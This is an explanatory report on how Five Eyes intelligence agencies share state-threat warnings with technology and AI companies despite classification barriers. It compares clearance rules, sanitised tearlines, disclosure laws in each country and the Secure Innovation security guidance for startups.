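# How the UK and its Five Eyes allies warn technology firms about state threats, compared with the United States

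## What agencies know, what firms need, and why secrecy gets in the way

A state threat is hostile activity by or for a foreign government, such as espionage, theft of technology, cyber intrusion or covert investment. Technology companies are often targets, and intelligence agencies are the most likely to notice a threat early. In the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, those agencies also try to warn the firms concerned. The United States organises this work differently from the other four countries ("the allies"), but secrecy hampers officials in all five because they are usually not allowed to show a firm the intelligence they hold.

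In an invented example, an agency learns from a secret source that a foreign intelligence service wants the training code of a thirty-person company that develops AI models. The service plans to get it by having a fake recruiter befriend two of the company's engineers. Nobody at the company is allowed to read the intelligence report, because nobody there has a security clearance (a government's decision, after vetting, that a person may see information up to a given level of secrecy). The company is unaware of the threat, even though the officer who wrote the report knows what it should do tomorrow morning.

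Governments want such companies protected. In June 2026 a memo from President Trump directed US national security agencies to guard frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) and the data centres behind them from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). But an order to protect a company does not by itself let anyone share secret information with it. Several rules prevent such sharing, and together they make up the classification barrier, meaning any rule or practice that stops secret information from reaching a firm that could act on it.

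### The rules that keep the file shut

**Classification levels.** Britain sorts government information into three tiers under the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024). OFFICIAL covers most public-sector information, SECRET covers material whose compromise could threaten life or seriously damage the country's security, and TOP SECRET covers exceptionally sensitive material that officials assume hostile states will spend years trying to get. The American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The White House's executive order *Classified National Security Information* (2009) defines them by whether a leak would cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage. Britain has no Confidential tier and generally protects a partner's Confidential material as if it were SECRET, according to the UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020),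 so a Confidential American document usually gets heavier protection in Britain than in the United States.

**Security clearance.** In Britain, a Security Check gives regular access to SECRET material, and Developed Vetting gives regular access to TOP SECRET material. According to the UK government's *National security vetting*, the Security Check covers criminal records, credit history and MI5's files, and Developed Vetting adds a full review of personal finances, a detailed interview and enquiries with referees. To see classified information, an American must have a favourable eligibility decision, sign a nondisclosure agreement and need to know the information.

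The company in the example cannot simply apply for a clearance. British vetting starts when someone identifies a requirement and a sponsor opens the case, according to guidance from UKSV, the government's vetting service. In the United States, an employer decides whether an employee needs access to work on a classified contract, and individuals cannot apply on their own, according to the *FAQs* of the DCSA, the Pentagon agency that oversees cleared contractors. The employer also needs a clearance and cannot request its own, under a regulation quoted in Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*. The paper adds that the DCSA returns 67% of the packages it receives as incomplete and publishes no processing time. A startup that sells nothing secret to the government therefore has no ordinary way to get a clearance.

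Not every AI company would want its staff to go through security clearance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points to questions about finances, sexual preferences and drug habits, and to limits on foreign travel, even for scientific conferences. It predicts that security this strict would badly hurt recruitment, retention and the speed of research. UKSV's *Vetting explained* describes a gentler process, in which staff ask only about matters relevant to risk at the level of clearance sought. Both descriptions can be right, because a question about someone's debts can be relevant to risk and still feel intrusive.

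A clearance makes a person eligible to see classified documents, but the **need-to-know** rule also requires a legitimate use for each one. British policy balances this against a "need-to-share", which lets officials share a document beyond its original recipients when that would create value, provided they get the approvals its classification requires. The startup would easily pass this test but fail the others. A document may also carry a nationality marking such as FIVE EYES ONLY, which excludes an engineer from France or India, however thoroughly vetted, unless the document's creator consents. This seriously limits companies that hire researchers from all over the world.

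Under **originator control**, whoever supplied a piece of intelligence must agree before anyone passes it on. Britain applies this rule strictly to what its partners send. Officials use a partner's classified information only for the purpose the partner gave it for, and they do not disclose even unclassified material to a third party without the originator's authorisation. If Australia supplied a tip about a London startup, British officials would need Australia's agreement before warning the startup. The default within the United States is looser. An agency may, without asking, pass another agency's classified information to people who are eligible to see it, unless the originator has marked the document as needing prior permission.

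Sanitising intelligence means rewriting it so that it can be shared without revealing how the agency obtained it. American agencies do this with "tearlines", portions of a report that give its substance but leave out sensitive sources, methods and operational details. The rules are in *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. A 2017 ODNI directive, *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, calls for tearlines at the lowest classification that still protects the source. British police do something similar. Under College of Policing guidance, staff create a new report with its own reference number and lock away the original, which holds the source's details.

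**The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP).** Once a warning is unclassified, a coloured label tells the recipient how far it may travel. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), from America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines the labels:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only.
- TLP:AMBER may go to people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know, and TLP:AMBER+STRICT stays inside the organisation.
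- TLP:GREEN may circulate within a community, such as cyber security professionals, but not publicly.
- TLP:CLEAR has no limit.

These labels have no legal force and are separate from classification. People follow them because those who break them stop receiving information. The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) commits US agencies to honouring the labels that companies put on information they volunteer, unless law or policy conflicts. A strict label can still defeat the purpose of a warning, because a chief executive who hears something at TLP:RED is not allowed to repeat it to the engineer who would have to fix the problem.

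### What a warning contains

A warning can cover five things: who is behind the threat, what they want, what method they are using, how the agency knows, and what the firm should do.

In the invented case, the intelligence report might record that on Tuesday an officer of the foreign service, on a phone the agency was tapping, told a colleague that the fake recruiter had won the trust of two engineers and would soon ask for the training code. In a sanitised version, the agency could tell the company that a foreign state is approaching its engineers through a fake recruiter and wants its training code. It could also advise the company to find out which staff have been approached and to reduce the number of people who can copy the code. This version leaves out the officer, the day and the tapped phone. The secret is mostly how the agency knew, and a security manager loses almost nothing without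 it because the manager acts on the target, the method and the advice.

Knowing who is behind a threat is useful to a firm but not always necessary. A firm can block a fake recruiter without knowing which country sent him. But a state has more patience and money than a criminal gang, and a board will pay for stronger defences if it knows the firm faces a state. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a centre for exchanging threat information with frontier AI developers, and lists attribution among the things agencies should supply, along with profiles of attackers, software flaws that have no fix yet and real-time alerts about operations against the AI sector. All of this information concerns the attacker, the target or the method, so a developer could use it without learning where it came from.

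The firm does lose a way to judge how far to trust the warning. An engineering team that has to drop its work for a week and rebuild its access controls will reasonably ask how sure the agency is. The tearline directive partly addresses this for raw, unevaluated reports that identify specific people, places or targets in the United States. It requires their tearlines to state how credible the source is (the standard terms include "undetermined" and "potentially credible"), with as much context as the writer can give without exposing the source.

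Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (the UK NCSC) handles the same difficulty with a fixed scale of probability words. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, draws on classified intelligence as well as industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. It says that AI will "almost certainly" make parts of cyber intrusion more effective, and that there is a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lag. Readers learn how confident the analysts are without learning which judgements rest on secrets. This works well partly because the judgements are so broad, but that also means a startup could not learn from such a document that a foreign service had targeted it.

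### When the detail gives away the source

Sometimes the information a firm needs is the same information an agency must keep secret. Suppose only four people in a foreign intelligence service know which company it has chosen to target. If the service finds out that the company has been warned, it knows that one of the four is talking or that someone is listening to them. The timing of a warning can also expose its source. A warning after a break-in might have come from anyone who examined the company's network, but one given before the first approach could only have come from inside the operation.

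Even if the company leaks nothing, the recruiter will suspect a warning if both engineers stop answering him on the same afternoon. The 2009 White House order also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items when the combination reveals something that the separate items do not.

This affects small firms most. Sending a warning to a thousand companies conceals which one is the real target, but sending it to a single company reveals the target through the choice of recipient. More specific and useful warnings therefore tend to put the source at greater risk, and careful drafting can only partly reduce that risk.

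American rules require a tearline on most threat reports under originator control, and an unclassified one on raw reporting that identifies a specific domestic target. But the ODNI directive also lets writers omit counterintelligence information, anything that would identify the source, and material that a foreign partner has restricted. A foreign service's plan to target engineers at an AI company is counterintelligence information almost by definition. The officer in the example could therefore be required to write a releasable version but allowed to omit the part the company needs.

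Other agencies may request a tearline, and the originating agency should normally answer within seven days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or to the country, including its critical infrastructure. If it refuses, it must give a justification, and the requester can appeal to the head of the originating agency and, as a last resort, to the Director of National Intelligence. The company plays no part in this process because it does not know the report exists.

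An emergency exception exists as well. Under the 2009 order an agency head may disclose classified information to people without clearances when that is necessary to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency must keep both the information and the number of recipients to a minimum and promptly tell the originator, and the information stays classified afterwards. The quiet theft of training code threatens nobody's life. An official would have to treat it as a matter of homeland defence, and it is easy to imagine a cautious one declining to. (The statutes that govern disclosure are a separate matter from these handling rules.)

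If officials cannot word a warning safely, they can look for the same fact in an open or commercial source, make the warning general enough to apply to a whole industry, wait until the operation comes to light in some other way, or say nothing. A company that hears nothing cannot tell whether it is safe or whether the agency is withholding a warning to protect someone.

### Which agencies do the warning

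Each of the five countries divides the work between cyber security on one side and spies, insiders and physical security on the other.

| Country | Cyber security | Spies, insiders and physical security |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | UK NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ | National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of MI5 |
| Australia | Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), through its Australian Cyber Security Centre | Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) |
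| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre), part of the Communications Security Establishment | Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) |
| New Zealand | National Cyber Security Centre, part of the Government Communications Security Bureau | New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS) |
| United States | CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security; National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency | Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which also investigates cyber intrusions; National Counterintelligence and Security Center (the US counterintelligence centre) |

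The United States has more agencies involved, and a startup may not know which one to contact. The NSA's main defensive duty is to protect the government's most sensitive networks. In June 2026 President Trump signed a policy that designates the NSA's director as national manager for "national security systems", as Edwards reported in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The US counterintelligence centre mostly writes guidance, including the American version of Secure Innovation, a set of security advice for young technology companies.

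The UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all put their public cyber adviser inside a signals intelligence agency, which intercepts communications, while America's public adviser, CISA, belongs to a civilian department. An adviser at the UK NCSC works for the same organisation as the analysts who read the intercepts, so that organisation can settle internally what a warning may reveal. CISA has staff with clearances but depends on the NSA to share signals intelligence with it. One drawback of the allied arrangement is that the organisation advising a firm also has to protect the source of the intelligence.

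Despite classification, agencies in all five countries get information to firms in four main forms. General advice describes common methods and sensible precautions, and need not mention any particular operation. Public warnings describe a particular threat and often name the state behind it. Technical alerts list signs of an intrusion, called indicators, that a firm can search for on its own network, such as an internet address or a file's fingerprint. In confidential briefings, officials tell a few chosen people at a firm more than they would publish.

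## Deciding what may be disclosed, and under what legal power

An official has to decide whether to release each warning. In the invented case of the fake recruiter and the thirty-person AI company, the officer who holds the report must find out whose intelligence it is, whether a foreign partner must consent, and whether the law lets the agency tell a private company. If a warning is allowed, the officer chooses its form and sets limits on what the company may do with it.

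### The release decision, step by step

The officer first checks who owns the intelligence, because one report often draws on several agencies. An MI5 report on the recruiter might combine a GCHQ intercept, a tip from Australia and MI5's own surveillance, so the officer may need several permissions to release one paragraph.

If the company is foreign, more conditions apply. Under the UK government's rules on international exchanges, officials should give British classified information to a foreign government or company only when:

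- there is a demonstrable business requirement;
- the recipient needs to know;
- the originator has already consented;
- the recipient is able and willing to protect the material;
- both sides have agreed on security arrangements.

A young American AI company with an open-plan office and no approved safe would probably fail the requirement to protect the document, even if everyone involved thought the company should see it.

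The British officer next needs Australia's consent to pass on its tip. Sharing it without asking could be a crime, because the Official Secrets Act 1989 criminalises damaging disclosures of confidential information obtained from another state. Australia's consent might also be narrower than the officer wants. People who are not British usually need the partner's written approval before they see its Confidential or Secret material, so permission to brief the company's British chief executive would not cover its French head of security.

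The officer then needs a legal power to disclose the information to a private company, and the countries differ a great deal on this.

The officer can sanitise the intelligence and send an unclassified warning, or give a classified one to someone with a clearance. A company with no cleared staff will normally get an unclassified warning. An agency cannot have engineers cleared in advance at firms that might one day need a warning, because vetting needs a confirmed requirement.

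The last decision is what the recipient may do with the warning, which may be restricted even if it is unclassified. When Britain sends OFFICIAL material to a partner, the partner handles it as unclassified but should not publish it or pass it to a third party without the British originator's consent. Traffic Light Protocol labels depend on trust, but the law can also protect confidential briefings in Britain. Under the Official Secrets Act, a person who receives protected information from an official in confidence can commit an offence by making a damaging disclosure of it.

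### Broad powers in Britain, Australia and New Zealand

British law limits the purposes for which MI5 may disclose information, rather than listing permitted recipients. Under the *Security Service Act 1989*, MI5's Director-General must ensure that the service discloses information only so far as necessary for its functions, for preventing or detecting serious crime, or for criminal proceedings. MI5's main function is to protect national security, including against espionage. Warning a company about a foreign spy falls well within that function, and the Act does not require MI5 to ask a minister first.

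MI5 may not disclose information for use in deciding whether somebody should get or keep a job, except under provisions that the Secretary of State has approved. It is therefore legally simpler for MI5 to warn a company about an outsider than about a member of its staff. If one of the two engineers had already agreed to help the recruiter, the company would want to know so that it could dismiss the engineer, but MI5 would have to follow the approved provisions before telling it.

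GCHQ, the parent of the UK NCSC, has a similar test under the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*, but without the allowance for serious crime. The Act also lets GCHQ advise any organisation, any person or the general public, in Britain or abroad, on protecting information whenever it considers this appropriate. The UK NCSC can therefore lawfully warn American companies as well as British ones, provided the other steps are in order.

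The *Counter-Terrorism Act 2008* lets each agency use information obtained for one of its functions in carrying out another, whether or not terrorism is involved. What GCHQ learns from foreign intercepts can therefore inform its advice to companies. The Act also provides that disclosures by the agencies do not breach duties of confidence or other restrictions, but it does not override data protection law or the parts of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that restrict how intercepted communications are handled. Because the intelligence in the invented case came from a tapped phone, the officer would have to check those restrictions before drafting anything.

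Companies that report back to the agencies get some protection too. The government's explanatory notes to the *Counter-Terrorism Act 2008* confirm that anyone may give the intelligence services information to help them carry out their functions, despite a duty to keep it confidential. A startup could hand over the recruiter's messages even if it had signed a confidentiality agreement with his supposed employer. The provision does not cover what the startup tells a competitor who might be the next target.

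Australia's law is about as broad as Britain's. The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Act 1979 lets ASIO's Director-General, or someone acting with the Director-General's authority, communicate intelligence for purposes relevant to security to anyone appropriate to those purposes. Amendments passed in 2024 restrict how government bodies may use information that a company volunteers to the Australian Signals Directorate about a cyber incident. Regulators generally cannot use that information to take civil action against the company, but they can still obtain the same facts by other means, so the company does not have immunity.

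In New Zealand, the Intelligence and Security Act 2017 allows the agencies to provide intelligence to any person, or class of persons, whom the responsible minister has authorised to receive it. The minister can authorise a whole class in advance, so approval need not delay each warning. The Privacy Act 2020 permits a firm that wants to report back to disclose personal information when it reasonably believes that an intelligence agency needs the information to do its job. This deals with the privacy objection but does not protect the firm against every other kind of claim.

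### Canada before and after Bill C-70

Until June 2024, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) had no power to give a company specific information solely to help it protect itself. Bill C-70, the Countering Foreign Interference Act, created that power. Canada shows the effect of a disclosure law most clearly because the same service has operated before and after the change.

The Government of Canada's *Amendments to CSIS Act Disclosure Authorities* lists some options that CSIS had under the old law. CSIS could give anyone general, unclassified information. It could say more if it reasonably expected to collect new information in return, known as "give to get". It could also disclose information to reduce a threat if it had reasonable grounds to believe that a particular activity was a threat and reasonably expected the disclosure to reduce it. For this, it had to consult other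 departments where appropriate and sometimes get a warrant from the Federal Court. CSIS could also disclose information in the public interest with the minister's approval, but only to ministers and federal officials.

CSIS could probably have warned the invented company even under the old law, because it knew of a particular recruiter and a particular plan. But if CSIS had learned only that a foreign state wanted this kind of training code, and that this company was a likely target, it would have had no specific threat to reduce and could have given only a general briefing. The government gives a similar example, in which a politician in one of Canada's northern territories joins the cabinet and CSIS knows that a foreign state wants access to the territory's resources. The old law allowed CSIS to give the politician only a general, unclassified briefing, but the new law lets it share classified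 information about how and why the foreign state is targeting the politician.

Companies had asked for the change. When the government introduced the bill in May 2024, the Business Council of Canada's *New national security law urgently needed* (2024) described business leaders as "fending for themselves" under the old legislation. That somewhat overstates the problem, since CSIS already had its threat-reduction power, but the council was right that CSIS often could not give companies specific information when it would have helped most.

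The new power is in section 19 of the Government of Canada's *Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act* (2024), and the government calls its use a "resiliency disclosure". CSIS may disclose information to any person or entity to build resilience against threats to Canada's security, on three conditions:

- CSIS has already given the information to a federal department or agency whose work it concerns.
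- It contains no personal information about a Canadian citizen, a permanent resident or anyone in Canada, except the individual receiving it.
- It does not name a Canadian company or other Canadian entity, except the one receiving it.

Under these conditions, if the invented company were in Toronto, CSIS could tell it that a foreign service wanted its code and was using a fake recruiter. CSIS could not tell the company which two engineers the recruiter had befriended, because that is personal information about people in Canada, but it could speak to each engineer about their own situation. If the recruiter claimed to represent a shell company registered in Ontario, CSIS could not name the shell company either, although the name is the one thing a security manager could search for in the firm's email.

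For such cases, the amended Act also lets the Minister of Public Safety authorise CSIS to disclose information to anyone, including a company, if the minister considers this essential in the public interest and that interest clearly outweighs any invasion of privacy. CSIS must then report the disclosure as soon as practicable to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, the independent body that reviews its work. With the minister's approval, CSIS could name the engineers and the shell company, but it would have to take one startup's problem to a cabinet minister.

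CSIS's *Narwhal/IJF interview request* (2025), a spokesperson's email to journalists at two Canadian news organisations, reports 28 resiliency disclosures in 2024. That is roughly one a week from 20 June, when the main power came into force. The recipients included industry, other levels of government, and ethnic, cultural and religious communities, but the email does not give the number of companies. By 22 October 2025, sixteen months after the law changed, CSIS had not used the route through the minister. It was still considering formal mechanisms for sharing with people outside government, and a proposed Canada Security Alliance Council was only a concept.

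The older powers remain in use alongside the new one. CSIS (2026), in its public report for 2025, counts 16 threat reduction measures, one of them under a warrant. In one type of measure, CSIS gives a third party information so that the third party can act against a threat if it chooses. The total also includes measures in which CSIS interferes with a threat directly, so it does not show how often companies received such information.

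### The United States and a law that keeps expiring

The American statute most relevant to companies is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called "CISA 2015" and not to be confused with the agency CISA. It covers defensive measures and cyber threat indicators, such as an internet address that a foreign service uses to break into networks. It probably does not cover information about a recruiter who persuades an engineer to copy out the training code and hand it over in a café, so American agencies would have to rely on their other powers for that part of the invented case.

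Under the Act, the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the secretaries of homeland security and defense must issue joint procedures for sharing information the government holds. Those procedures must provide for the timely sharing of classified indicators with companies whose representatives have suitable clearances, and for sharing indicators at an unclassified level when the government can declassify them. All sharing is subject to the protection of classified information and intelligence sources. The Act does not oblige agencies to release any particular secret, and by its express terms it creates no duty to warn.

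Companies get much firmer promises. The Act protects them from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share indicators with the government or with each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). To qualify, a company must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, and it generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's channel when it shares with the government. The antitrust protection matters because competitors who exchange information can otherwise be suspected of collusion. With it, two rival AI companies could compare the addresses used to attack them without each needing a long legal opinion.

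Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025. It stayed lapsed through a government shutdown until a funding law in mid-November revived it to 30 January 2026. After a second, much shorter lapse, another funding law in early February extended it to the end of September. Byte Back, a law-firm blog, noted that these extensions left the Act's requirements and protections unchanged. In September 2026 a stopgap bill moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave that deadline in late November. At the start of December 2026, the Act is in force but due to expire within days.

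Few people in Congress oppose the Act itself. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee and will not support a long-term renewal without a free speech amendment, which would make it illegal for the government to press social media companies to restrict what people post. According to Roll Call, the committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, has sponsored two bills that would extend the Act through fiscal 2035, one of which would have applied its protections retroactively to the first lapse. A House committee unanimously approved a separate bill in 2025, but the full House had not taken it up by October 2026. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that business groups have since asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill. Banks and utilities are among those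 asking, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

It is less clear how much harm the uncertainty has done. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the Act's uncertain status might have discouraged new organisations from starting. The alliance's members already had lawyers, contracts and a habit of sharing, so they are the companies least likely to stop. An AI startup deciding whether to share for the first time is in a weaker position, and a law with a week left to run will not reassure its lawyers.

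Daniel also wants the Act updated for AI. Its definitions date from 2015, and he would like them to cover "distillation attacks", in which somebody copies a company's model by training another model on its outputs. He thinks the existing wording arguably covers much of what AI companies need to share. But a company has to be fairly sure that the Act covers a disclosure before relying on its protection, and the current wording may not make that clear enough.

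### How a release goes wrong

The Canadian gap before 2024 is the clearest example of an agency lacking legal power. A refusal by a partner is harder to resolve, because changing domestic law does not help. If Australia will not let Britain warn a company, British officials can propose vaguer wording and ask again, or issue a general warning instead, but they cannot overrule Australia. No official has authority over both governments, whereas the Director of National Intelligence can settle such a dispute between two American agencies.

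A warning can arrive too late even if everyone approves it. An American agency may take a week to answer a tearline request, a partner may need to consult its own source-handlers, lawyers have to check the legal power, and in Canada CSIS must first have passed the information to a relevant federal department. These steps are reasonable, but the recruiter in the example was going to ask for the code "soon". If officials take the steps one after another, the company may have lost the code by the time it is warned. Officials can save some time by writing the releasable version at the same time as the secret report, and by asking the partner while the lawyers are still working.

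Sharing warnings also depends on staff, funding and forums for cooperation, which a disclosure law alone does not guarantee. Daniel reported that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had been sending fewer alerts, which he attributed to lower staffing and funding. Threat Beat's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security closed the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a forum for officials and companies, in March 2025, and that nothing had replaced it by February 2026.

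### Which barriers are law and which are habit

People inside and outside government often say they "can't" share something. The barrier may be a statute, a written policy or agreement, or only the way officials are used to working.

| Barrier | What it rests on | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's ban on naming other Canadians or Canadian companies in a resiliency disclosure | Statute | The minister, case by case, or Parliament |
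| Britain's restrictions on intercepted material and on information used in employment decisions | Statute | Parliament; for employment, the Secretary of State can approve provisions |
| A partner's consent | Agreements and policy, with a criminal offence behind them in Britain | The partner |
| Classification levels and clearance requirements | Mostly government policy: an "administrative system" in the Cabinet Office's words, and a presidential order in the United States | The government, or the originator by downgrading a document |
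| Not asking a partner, or sending general advice when a specific warning would be lawful | Habit | The officials themselves |

Britain's classification tiers are administrative policy, which is easier to change than law. Individual officers must still follow them, and an officer who disregards them can break the Official Secrets Act.

Habit is the hardest of these to see from outside. For example, perhaps CSIS left its power unused because no case before October 2025 needed the minister's approval, or perhaps because officers preferred to leave out the names and avoid asking. Officers do have an incentive to be too cautious, since they will have to answer for a warning that exposes a source but will rarely hear a complaint from a company that never knew it was a target.

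## General advice for startups: Secure Innovation

Officials can help a company without disclosing secrets if they give every company the same advice. Secure Innovation, the Five Eyes' joint security advice for young technology companies, takes this approach. Anyone can download it, so officers don't have to ask a partner's consent or check a reader's clearance. But it contains nothing about current operations.

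### From a British campaign to five national versions

The advice began as a British campaign by NPSA (MI5's protective security arm) and the UK NCSC. The two agencies wrote it with people from the emerging technology sector, according to NPSA's *Five Eyes launches the Five Principles of Secure Innovation*. Lindy Cameron, then head of the UK NCSC, told Computer Weekly in October 2023 that the agencies had "strengthened" the advice, which suggests that some version was in use before the allies joined.

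The campaign went international that month, when the heads of MI5, the FBI, ASIO, CSIS and NZSIS appeared together at Stanford University on 17 October 2023. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, knew of no earlier occasion when all five had appeared in public together. The Hoover Institution (2023) hosted the event and published a transcript. The chiefs talked mostly about Chinese theft of technology and launched five shared principles for protecting against it. They did not list the principles on stage. When the moderator, Condoleezza Rice, asked what they were, MI5's Ken McCallum referred people to the website.

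Wray said startups needed the help because, somewhere between "four guys in a garage" and a thriving business, a company's technology becomes interesting to China before its security has caught up. McCallum said it would be "a false victory" to make the average startup as hard an intelligence target as MI5, because that would stifle the openness the agencies were trying to protect.

McCallum also told the BBC at the time of the meeting that Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. MI5 and its partners have issued public alerts about this kind of recruitment. He did not explain how MI5 had arrived at the number, what counted as an approach, or how many people had replied. At Stanford, he described startups and university spin-outs as targets only in general terms and did not say how many companies had been affected. A national total is among the safest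 figures an agency can release because it doesn't identify any particular operation or source, but for the same reason it can't help a founder tell whether a recruiter who contacts an employee is a spy.

On 28 October 2024 all five countries launched full guidance. The UK NCSC's *Five Eyes launch shared security advice campaign for tech startups* (2024) says that more than 500 British companies had by then used an online tool to make their own action plan. The American announcement, ODNI's *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups* (2024), has much the same wording and also promises "consistent and consolidated advice". NZSIS's *Secure Innovation* explains that each partner wrote its own guidance from the shared principles, so the documents behind the announcements vary a good deal.

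### What the British booklet tells a founder to do

*Secure Innovation*, a 2023 booklet from NPSA and the UK NCSC, is for founders and leaders of startups. It arranges its measures under the five principles, and most of the measures require more attention than money.

The **Know the threats** part is very short. It lists states, competitors and criminals as threats, and gives three reasons why a state might steal a startup's technology: to speed up its own development, to repress its own people, or to gain a military advantage. It does not name any hostile country.

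**Secure your environment.** *Secure Innovation* advises a company to start by making a board member responsible for security. The company should then list the assets it could not survive losing, which may include people and knowledge as well as code, and consider what threatens each one, how likely that is and how much damage it would do. Next, it should put a physical or virtual barrier around each of these assets, limit access to trusted people who need it, and keep backups separate from the main system. The minimum for IT is a firewall, antivirus software, strong passwords, multi-factor authentication for important accounts, up-to-date software and a way to wipe a lost device.

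These steps would have helped the thirty-person company in the earlier example. If only four of its staff could copy the training code, the fake recruiter would have had to befriend one of those four rather than just any two engineers.

Secure Innovation advises companies to design security into their products from the start. They should also know what intellectual property they have, how they will protect it and what the law is in each country where they operate. The booklet gives no advice specific to AI models.

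**Secure your partnerships.** *Secure Innovation* advises companies to ask, before working with an investor, supplier or collaborator, why they want the partnership, who the partner is, what they will share and how they will protect it. It illustrates the danger with a case that *The Times* reported in 2020. Smiths (Harlow), a British engineering company, accepted a takeover offer from an overseas investor and agreed to hand over technology and training in return for part of the sale price. Two years later the investor had still not completed the purchase. By then Smiths had lost its licence to make military equipment for Western powers because of its links with the investor, and was facing administration.

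**Secure your growth.** A larger company has more staff, travel and foreign customers. Secure Innovation advises it to check before exporting whether its products, software or technical knowledge are on the UK's export control lists and so need a licence. It should also consider the risks of each trip abroad and find out whether a foreign government could lawfully demand data stored in that country. The guidance recommends checking recruits' identity, employment history, criminal record and references, among other things, with more thorough checks for riskier roles. It also recommends writing and testing a plan for security incidents, and monitoring computers and staff for unusual behaviour.

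The last of these is delicate in a small firm where everyone knows everyone. The booklet recommends responding supportively to employees whose work or behaviour changes, partly because a grievance can become a security risk. Staff should also find it easy to report concerns without anyone being blamed. In 2020, criminals tried to pay a Tesla employee to install malware at one of the company's factories, and the plan failed because the employee reported it.

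All five of the booklet's case studies come from published sources: two Reuters reports, one report each from the BBC and *The Times*, and an article by the consultancy S-RM. Only the Smiths (Harlow) case concerns a British company. The others took place in the Netherlands and the United States. MI5 must know of British cases that would fit a founder's situation better, but it can use press reports without getting permission from whoever produced the intelligence. The booklet also gets a date wrong, saying that a Chinese wind turbine maker was convicted in 2011 of stealing an American company's trade secrets, while citing a Reuters report of the conviction from January 2018.

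### A twenty-person startup and a foreign investor

Suppose a London AI startup has 20 staff, a promising model for designing industrial materials and enough money for four more months. A venture fund its founders have never heard of offers £4 million for a fifth of the company. The fund is registered offshore, and its partners live in a third country. Before signing, the partners want one of their engineers to spend two days with the training code.

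If the founders had followed the booklet, they would already have listed the training code as a critical asset, so the request for two days with it should make them pause. They would ask what they want from this investor besides money, who is behind the fund, and what they could hold back until the deal was done. They would learn from the Smiths (Harlow) case what can happen to a firm that hands over its knowledge before it has been paid in full. They would also read that an early choice of partner can deter later investors and customers.

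The booklet tells companies to conduct due diligence on investors but does not explain how. The American version, the US counterintelligence centre's *Secure Innovation*, lists questions to ask. Does the partner have links to a foreign military, police force or security service? Where does the money come from, directly and indirectly? Could a foreign government compel the partner to hand over data?

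The most practical help is Australia's *Investee Due Diligence Guidance* (2026), a 33-page document from the Department of Home Affairs with a checklist for small and medium-sized technology companies considering an investor. It advises them to settle their deal-breakers before looking for money, then to check how the investor found them, whether the amount on offer is unusual, and whether the investor wants sensitive technology before any formal agreement. The last check would count against the invented fund. The guidance also warns that even a minority stake can give a hostile investor influence, so the founders should be cautious even though the fund wants only a fifth of the company.

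One of its case studies closely resembles the invented deal. A foreign venture capital firm, registered offshore and with partners in a third country, offered money to a startup. Existing investors noticed that the terms referred to a "side letter", which would have given the firm access to sensitive intellectual property and the startup's technical plans. The startup negotiated away the most intrusive terms but took the money because it needed funding to keep going. Many such cases probably end this way, because founders like those in London, with four months of money left, still need funding even if they follow a checklist.

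The founders also cannot learn from any of these documents whether a foreign intelligence service controls the fund. Suppose MI5 knows that the same people approached two other AI companies last year under a different name. The founders would search for the fund and find a respectable website and a valid registration, because anybody who sets up a front company arranges both. The booklet would stay the same even if MI5 learned more about the fund. NPSA's advisers speak to some firms in private, but the founders would have to be in touch with them already or think of asking.

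The government could protect the training code without sharing its intelligence with the founders. The National Security and Investment Act lets officials examine an investment and then block it or attach conditions. According to White & Case's *UK FDI*, the government called in 60 deals in 2025-26 and issued final orders in nine of them, blocking one and imposing conditions, such as security requirements, on the other eight. But notification is generally compulsory only when an investor takes more than 25% of a company in a sensitive sector, so officials might never learn of the sale of a one-fifth stake unless somebody reported it voluntarily.

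### How the national versions differ

| Country | Advice for companies | Advice on investment | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Booklet, summary, quick start guide and online action plan | Separate booklet for investors | Campaign page still live in April 2026; subsidised reviews open to applications |
| Australia | Two-page "placemat" from ASIO | 33-page guide for companies vetting investors, from Home Affairs | Investment guide new in 2026 |
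| Canada | Short web page, also aimed at researchers | Short web page for investors | Both pages dated July 2025 |
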